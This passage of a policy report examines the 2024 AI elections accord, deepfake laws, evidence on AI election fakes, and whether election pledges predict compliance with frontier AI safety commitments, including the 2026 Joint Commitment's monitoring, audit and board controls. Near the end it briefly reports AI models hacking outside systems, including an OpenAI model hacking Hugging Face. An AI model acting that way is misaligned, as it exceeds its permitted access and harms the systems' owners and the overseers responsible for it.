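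Rep. Kevin Mullin's group asked Meta how its staff and budget for election integrity in 2026 compared with those of 2020 and 2024, according to his office. A full answer would be useful because a company can keep its written policies while cutting the team that enforces them.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* on 20 October, two weeks before the vote, that senior lawmakers wanted social media and AI companies to strengthen their safeguards. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce--" their election security work in the final days.

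The next day, Warner told reporters he had sent 25 large technology companies a "fairly testy letter", probably the same one. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*, reports that he accused them of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he said.

Warner had good reason to complain because several platforms still missed many AI posts. But the accord contains no promise to remove or clearly label every election fake, and it had expired almost two years earlier. His description of the accord is closer to what a voter might have understood from its launch than to what the companies signed. He was also running for re-election, and his complaint came 13 days before the vote, too late to have much effect on it.

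After 2024, companies weakened some safeguards and strengthened others. Meta ended its US fact-checking partnerships, OpenAI and Google allowed more pictures of public figures, and Google made Gemini's visible watermark optional. But OpenAI added a more durable watermark and stricter rules for pictures of election fraud, and LinkedIn improved its labelling.

These changes do not show that the accord had kept companies' safeguards in place. If it had been the main reason for those safeguards, companies should have weakened their marking after it expired, but OpenAI and Google strengthened theirs. Meta's fact-checking decision came a week after the accord ended, but also less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House. The change of government explains the timing better than the accord's end does, because Trump and other Republicans had long accused fact-checkers of bias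 and the accord had never required fact-checkers.

Lawmakers may soon be able to learn more about the companies' reasons. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain the power to subpoena companies when they take control of both houses on 3 January 2027. Internal emails from early 2024 could show whether anyone introduced a safeguard sooner, or paid for one, because of the accord, which no outside test can show.

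### What the law requires

Laws on AI labels and election deepfakes make it harder to credit voluntary promises for recent improvements. The main ones stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Law | What it requires | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI companies must put machine-readable marks on their output; people and firms that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, with some exceptions | Became law in August 2024; these duties began on 2 August 2026, with a few more months for generators already on the market to add marks |
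| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users must add hidden marks to images, video and audio, offer visible ones, and provide a free detector | Signed in September 2024; in effect since 2 August 2026 |
| California's AB 2655 | Large platforms had to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes | Signed in September 2024; a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 |
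| California's AB 2839 | People could not distribute certain deceptive election media near a vote | Signed in September 2024; a federal judge blocked most of it that October and struck it down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii's election deepfake law | People could not recklessly share certain deceptive AI media during a campaign without a disclaimer | Signed in 2024; a federal judge struck it down in January 2026 |

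*'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) counted 16 states that had enacted legislation on AI in elections by the end of 2024, many of which required a disclaimer on synthetic media published close to an election. Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal law, but on 8 February 2024, eight days before the accord, the FCC ruled that existing law prohibited robocalls with AI-generated voices unless the recipient had agreed to them.

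Courts have ruled against laws aimed specifically at election fakes. The judge in the California cases, John Mendez, found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including much that is false. He struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. X had promised in the accord to seek to address deceptive election content, but it was among the companies that sued to block AB 2655, which would have made part of that work compulsory.

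X's position is consistent, since a company can support a voluntary goal and still object to a state telling it what to remove. But its objection shows how much at least one signatory valued making those decisions itself.

Laws that require marks on all AI media avoid part of the free-speech problem, because nobody has to judge whether a picture is political or deceptive. They also seem to have influenced companies more than the accord did. When Google made Gemini's visible watermark optional in August 2026, it kept the mark compulsory in countries that require it by law. The company, product and date were the same everywhere, so the difference between countries is unusually clear evidence that the law changed what Google did.

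OpenAI's decision is harder to interpret. It adopted SynthID and previewed a public checking tool in May 2026, less than three months before the European and Californian requirements took effect. California requires both hidden marks and a free detector, so the law is a more likely reason than OpenAI's 2024 promise. But OpenAI had been working on a watermark since about the time of the accord, and may have had several reasons for finishing it.

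A law does not guarantee compliance either. About half of the providers that Indicator and WITNESS checked in August 2026 still seemed to lack the public detector that California requires. But the state's attorney general can seek $5,000 per violation per day, whereas nobody could penalise a signatory that ignored the accord.

From 1 January 2027, California's law will require large platforms to show users the provenance signals they find in posts and will bar them from knowingly removing those signals. Until then, platforms can keep deleting C2PA records, as all eight did in The Washington Post's test.

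### Did the accord help to protect the 2024 elections?

AI fakes did not upend the 2024 elections, and some people credit the companies' precautions. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans "all mattered". Frazier attributes much of the calm to the AI companies' measures and wants governments to make them compulsory, because a future chief executive might drop them. But Schiff credits a mixture of laws, public pressure and company rules rather than the accord in particular, and Frazier does not mention the accord.

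The evidence that AI fakes were a small part of election misinformation is strong. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, collected studies from several countries:

| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Claims reviewed by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| United States | Election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
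| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. All these counts, like Meta's "less than 1%" figure, include only the fakes that somebody recognised. Still, a large number of effective fakes would probably have shown up in at least one of the counts.

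Deepfakes were already rare among the claims that fact-checkers reviewed in Bangladesh's election on 7 January 2024, almost six weeks before the accord's launch. In Argentina's 2023 election, both campaigns used AI heavily, but their material was mostly labelled or obviously fake. Something other than the accord must have limited deception in those elections, and it could have done so elsewhere later in 2024.

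Simon and Altay give three likely reasons, one of which is low demand. A fake has to reach people and hold their attention before it can persuade them, and voters already see more political messages than they can absorb. The people who consume most of the misinformation tend to look for it and can already find plenty online, so producing more does not necessarily enlarge its audience.

The second reason is that deceivers had cheaper methods. They could put a false caption on a real photograph, slow down a video or make something up. A Russian network tried to smear Kamala Harris with an invented hit-and-run story, using an actress in a staged video rather than a deepfake. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied AI use in elections around the world and found that half of it was not deceptive, and that people could have made the deceptive half cheaply without AI.

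The third reason is that most voters have firm beliefs and loyalties, which are hard to change by any method. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. In another study, researchers showed political ads to two million persuadable voters over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

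The explanation that voters have firm loyalties works better for fakes about candidates than for fakes about voting. A person who hears that election day has moved may miss the vote without changing any political belief. Studies of persuasion are little help in judging that risk, which the accord covered explicitly. Schiff told Tuquero that no massive last-minute campaign had misled voters about polling places in the 2024 US election, but firm loyalties cannot explain why this didn't happen.

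Company safeguards may still have helped a little. US intelligence officials said in September 2024 that foreign operators who wanted to use AI effectively would have to get around the tools' restrictions and avoid detection. Refusals also make casual misuse less convenient. But safeguards were probably not the main reason fakes were rare, because the 2024 tests of image generators and voice-cloning tools showed that deceivers had plenty of tools to choose from, and anyone could download an open model. PolitiFact, Tuquero's publication, easily got Meta AI to make pictures that supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio.

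People trying to deceive voters therefore seem to have had the means to make many more AI fakes than they did, so low demand and easy alternatives explain the small number better than the accord does. Simon and Altay acknowledge that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. A fake could still decide a very close local election without a national study detecting it.

### The harm to trust

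Election results are also a poor measure of whether voters still believe genuine evidence. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a picture of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that thousands of people had been there and that journalists had taken their own photographs. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, likewise blamed AI when CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum.

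Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty politician can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend." Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* lists it among the ways AI can damage elections even when little AI content is circulating.

Some experimental evidence supports the concern. In a small German study that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after learning that it was fake. But the participants saw only one short video, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted. Simon and Altay also doubt that AI gives liars much of an advantage, because politicians denied true stories long before AI existed, and their supporters often believed the denials.

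Warnings about AI may add to the distrust. The New Republic asked during the 2024 campaign whether the attention to AI was a larger threat than AI itself, and pointed to how eager technology companies seemed to make election commitments. Simon and Altay make a similar argument about alarmist coverage. This is a real drawback of a highly publicised accord, but giving no warning would have had drawbacks too, since voters need to know that a familiar voice on the phone may be fake.

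Most of the accord's measures could not have helped with the Harris crowd photograph. It was not AI-generated, so there was no request to refuse and no AI content to mark or detect. Signed metadata from the camera could have supported its authenticity, but the accord's promise was to mark AI content, and sceptics who ignored thousands of witnesses might well have doubted the metadata too.

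## Whether election pledges predict compliance with later safety commitments

A company's record on the 2024 election pledges is a weak predictor of whether it will keep a frontier safety commitment, a promise about how it will develop, test, secure or withhold its most capable models. The companies that reported most fully on elections have also tended to publish more about safety, but they are among the largest AI developers, which would probably publish more anyway. A poor record on the election pledges may be more informative than a good one, because a company that neglects a promise that is easy to keep has little reason to keep a harder one.

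### What a prediction would need

A researcher testing this connection would need the same companies in both groups and a safety promise made after the election pledge. The researcher would also need comparable measures of how well companies kept each promise, and enough companies to rule out luck. None of the three main sets of safety promises offers all of this:

| Safety promises | Date | Accord signatories that also made them | Main problem as a test |
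|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | From July 2023 | 10 | These companies made them before the accord |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 8 | Outsiders can easily check only whether a company published a plan |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026 | 4, plus the present owner of X | The first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

Comparable measures of election and safety compliance are the hardest to find. The Brennan Center graded what companies wrote about their own election work, so its grades can at best predict what companies will write about safety, not whether they would hold back a dangerous model, a decision outsiders rarely see.

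### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous weaknesses, to share information about risks, to mark AI-made audio and images, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

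Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 companies in August 2025. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.

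The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The scores measure disclosure as well as compliance, because the companies had promised to publish only some of this information. The researchers were also sometimes lenient, giving credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

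The companies did best on marking AI content, averaging 92%. That figure is inflated because companies that made no images or audio automatically got full marks. The eight that did averaged about 84%, still the highest for any commitment. Even this seems generous. Google and OpenAI both got full marks, including a point for developing a tool to recognise their own output, but neither gave the public a simple way to check until well after 2024.

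The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of them scoring zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit only the 17% in its summary. Companies have more reason to disclose little in this area, since describing their defences in detail could help a thief. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

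Adobe and Meta scored 100% on marking content and zero on protecting model weights. A company's score on one promise would therefore have been a poor guide to its score on another, even though both promises were in the same document and the same researchers scored them.

### The ten companies that signed both

Ten of the 16 companies also signed the accord. Because they had made their White House commitments five to seven months before signing it, comparing the two records can test whether companies are consistent, but not whether their election records predict later compliance.

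| Company | White House score | Election requests answered, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 |
| Google | 77% | 3 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 3 |
| Amazon | 67% | 2 |
| Meta | 67% | 2 |
| IBM | 53% | 1 |
| Adobe | 50% | 2 |
| Inflection AI | 37% | 1 |
| Stability AI | 37% | 2 |

The paper's text lists Adobe at 37%, but its averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%.

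Google, Microsoft and OpenAI answered all three requests for information about their election work, and all three are among the top six White House scorers. There are 120 ways to choose three companies from ten, and in 20 of them all three come from the top six:

C(6,3) ÷ C(10,3) = 20 ÷ 120 = 1/6

Chance alone would therefore produce this result one time in six, which is weak evidence of a connection.

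The table as a whole is a little more convincing. Companies that answered three requests had an average White House score of 78%, compared with 60% for those that answered two and 45% for those that answered one. But most of this pattern comes from the gap between the leading AI developers and everyone else. The top six are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models. Within that group, the companies that answered all three requests averaged 78% and the others 71%. Among the four outside it, those that answered two requests averaged 43% and those that answered one averaged 45%.

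Large companies also have an advantage on both measures, because they can employ people to answer a senator's letter and to publish the documents that Wang and colleagues looked for. Some of the same evidence may count in both records, since a company's public account of its watermarking for the accord could also have earned it points for the White House commitments.

Failure to report may carry over from one set of commitments to another more reliably than good reporting does. Inflection AI answered only one of the three election requests, and its reply discussed only the White House commitments. According to Wang and colleagues, it was also the only one of the seven original White House signatories that did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about their progress in 2024.

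### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Seoul commitments are a better test because companies made them three months after the accord. Sixteen companies signed them at an international AI summit in South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded further signatories in February 2025, for a total of 20. Eight of the 20 had signed the accord: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

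Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what thresholds it would consider them intolerable. The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. That is much firmer than the election pledge of "seeking to detect" fakes. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it decides when the promise applies.

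Unlike the accord, the Seoul commitments had a deadline. Companies were to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. That summit opened on 10 February.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so their Seoul promise, like the election accord, partly described work they had already done. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed the accord, released only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

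By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

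These results fit the election record well. Six of the eight companies that had also signed the accord published a framework. The other two, IBM and Inflection AI, were the only ones that had answered just one of the three election requests. The chance of picking that pair at random from the eight is 1 in 28.

This is the best evidence that the election record can predict compliance with later safety commitments, but it depends on only two companies, and both had other reasons not to publish. Inflection AI moved away from building leading models after Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. IBM was not competing to build the most powerful models and could argue that its existing governance was enough. Companies with little stake in the most advanced AI may put less effort into any pledge about it.

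Signing the accord was a weaker predictor of publishing a framework than answering the requests was. Of the eight Seoul signatories that had signed the accord, six published a framework, compared with six of the 12 that had not signed it. With so few companies, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the safety frameworks contained

A published framework may still fall short of what the company promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, graded the 16 original signatories shortly after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitments. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten, even though it had published a framework on time. The Midas Project also criticised every company's risk thresholds, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete.

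In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on industries with a longer history of managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, though the researchers fairly note that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the wording is often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

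The frameworks also differ on the most demanding promise, which is to halt a model's release or development. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 set conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development. Only six set both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon's set conditions for release but not for development, although the Seoul commitments covered both.

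Someone would still have to check whether companies met even precise conditions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to paying for outside compliance reviews. This made Anthropic's safety promise easier to verify than any commitment in the accord, though committing to a review is different from publishing its results.

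The later commitments have also moved away from elections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. METR found that only some of them covered large-scale persuasion, which could include election interference. A company could therefore comply fully with its framework without addressing political deepfakes.

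### Late reports and a dropped promise to pause

Three releases in 2025 tested whether companies would explain a model's risks when they launched it. Companies usually do this in a model card or system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. The White House commitments had included public reporting on models' capabilities, limits and safety, and the Seoul commitments had also included transparency.

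| Company and model | What happened | The company's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released in March 2025; model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Released in April 2025 without a system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Released in July 2025; model card about six weeks later | An adviser said the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities |

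TechCrunch reported Google's defence in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) and OpenAI's in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's is stronger, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but the public could already use it, and the label doesn't reduce the harm a model can do. The claim about Grok 4 may be true, but outsiders could not check it until xAI published its results.

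Google and OpenAI had both answered every request about their election work, so nobody could have predicted from that record that they would release these models without a safety report. Waiting for the reports could also have delayed a product launch, while writing a letter to a senator would not.

Anthropic changed a more important promise in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its framework had required it to stop developing or releasing a model if the model's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may become less safe.

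The argument has some force. A company that pauses alone does not stop its competitors, and it may lose the money and influence it needs for safety research. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping hurts its interests. The wording agreed in Seoul also made no exception for competitors' actions. Changing a policy openly is better than ignoring it in secret, but anyone who had relied on the old promise lost its protection.

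It would have been hard to predict from Anthropic's record that it would be the one to abandon such a commitment. The company had the second-highest White House score and the best grade from The Midas Project, and it had answered two of the three election requests.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies made new safety promises at the White House on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Four of them had signed the 2024 accord. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also owns X, another signatory of the 2024 accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the new commitment.

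The text of the accord is public. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that afternoon that full details were not yet available, but Trump posted the document on Truth Social later that day, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord may be confused with another AI document that the government had kept secret, a regulatory framework under an executive order Trump had signed earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

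The Joint Commitment has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also tries to ensure that they do not hack other systems.
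2. **Internal team:** A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **Outside auditor:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **Board committee:** An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The third layer improves on the 2024 accord, which gave no outsider a role in checking compliance. But an auditor who asks whether controls operate "as intended" is testing them against the company's own intentions, so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The auditor also reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings.

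The Joint Commitment originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
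| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members review its compliance |

These promises are specific and dated, unlike those in the 2024 accord. In early January, journalists will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name. But as Stan points out, there is no date by which an auditor must finish. The deadline for hiring an auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditor will apply. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board review, so a company that misses the date could say that it tried.

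Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no way to enforce the Joint Commitment. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding regulation and cannot see inside one another's laboratories.

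Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the Joint Commitment as a start. Its text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it was intended to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after AI models had hacked outside systems. NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, which will make it hard to credit the Joint Commitment with any results.

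### Why the election record might carry over

The best argument for expecting similar results is that the promises have similar weaknesses. The Brennan Center objected that companies could claim goodwill for signing the election accord without having to account for what they did next. The Midas Project warned of the same problem after the Seoul summit. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments had no mechanism for monitoring compliance and that their vague wording made it unclear what a company had to do.

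Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, in which it lists what it has done and says whether it would have done so anyway. They also want commitments to specify what evidence would count as success, and to apply only to companies for which they make sense. The election accord also didn't specify such evidence, and it applied to companies for which some of its commitments made little sense.

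Companies have also changed their own rules on both elections and safety. OpenAI and Anthropic each narrowed their bans on political campaigning, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but together they suggest that a company may keep a promise in either area only as long as it suits the company, if it can change that promise alone.

The election accord's record is more useful for judging promises than for ranking companies. Someone who knew how the accord had worked could reasonably have predicted that some Seoul signatories would publish vague documents that outsiders would struggle to check, but would have found it much harder to predict which company would break which promise.

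### Why it might not

Election pledges cost companies little to keep. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, for example, put little revenue at risk, since even the Republican National Committee had paid the company only about $9,700 in the 2026 election cycle. Safety commitments can cost much more, because they can delay or stop the release of a model on which a company has spent heavily.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a company considers only its own interests. It will keep a promise when:

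c < p × L

Suppose a company keeps a promise only when c < pL, where c is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that others discover a breach, and L is what the company would then lose. If L is $100 million and p is one in ten, the expected loss from a breach is $10 million. The company would keep a promise that costs $1 million and break one that costs $50 million, so observers could not predict from the first promise whether it would keep the second.

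A bad record is more informative than a good one. If a company breaks a promise that would cost $1 million to keep, it must expect to lose less than that from the breach, so it would also break a more expensive promise under the same conditions. A company's failure to answer three simple requests could therefore be a useful warning, while prompt replies are only slightly reassuring.

But breaking a safety commitment could do far more damage than breaking an election pledge, and so could have worse consequences for the company. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over an incident in which its AI hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Since 2026, a California law has also required large developers of frontier models to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores its framework now risks legal consequences as well as bad publicity. For these reasons, some companies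 that neglected the accord may take safety more seriously.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports both sides. Duball recounts that company emails seen by The New York Times suggest OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. But on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR. That pause probably cost OpenAI more than anything it did for the accord, and it is better evidence of whether the company will hold back a model than its election reports are. But the pause came after a damaging incident, so it may reflect recent pressure more than long-standing habits.

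### What happened in other industries

Other industries have tried voluntary pledges for longer, and researchers have had better data to test them with. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry adopted in the late 1980s. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main trade association required its members to take part, but in the early years it did not require outside checks or punish companies that did little.

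*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the toxic emissions reports that American factories had to file with the government to compare members of the programme with other chemical companies over several years. Members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. Plants owned by members raised their air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members.

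Neither result proves that AI pledges will fail. Chemical companies had to join Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, whereas AI companies could decline to sign the accord without losing much. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk that someone will misuse a model. But the studies had a group of non-members and figures that companies were legally required to report, and research on AI pledges lacks both. Judged only by its members' own accounts of their progress, Responsible Care would probably have looked like a success.

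The most relevant study for prediction is *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), which examined American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less likely to follow through if they had a poor history of compliance. Past conduct predicted later conduct in that case, but both involved the same kind of law, and the researchers could rely on inspectors' records rather than on companies' replies to letters.
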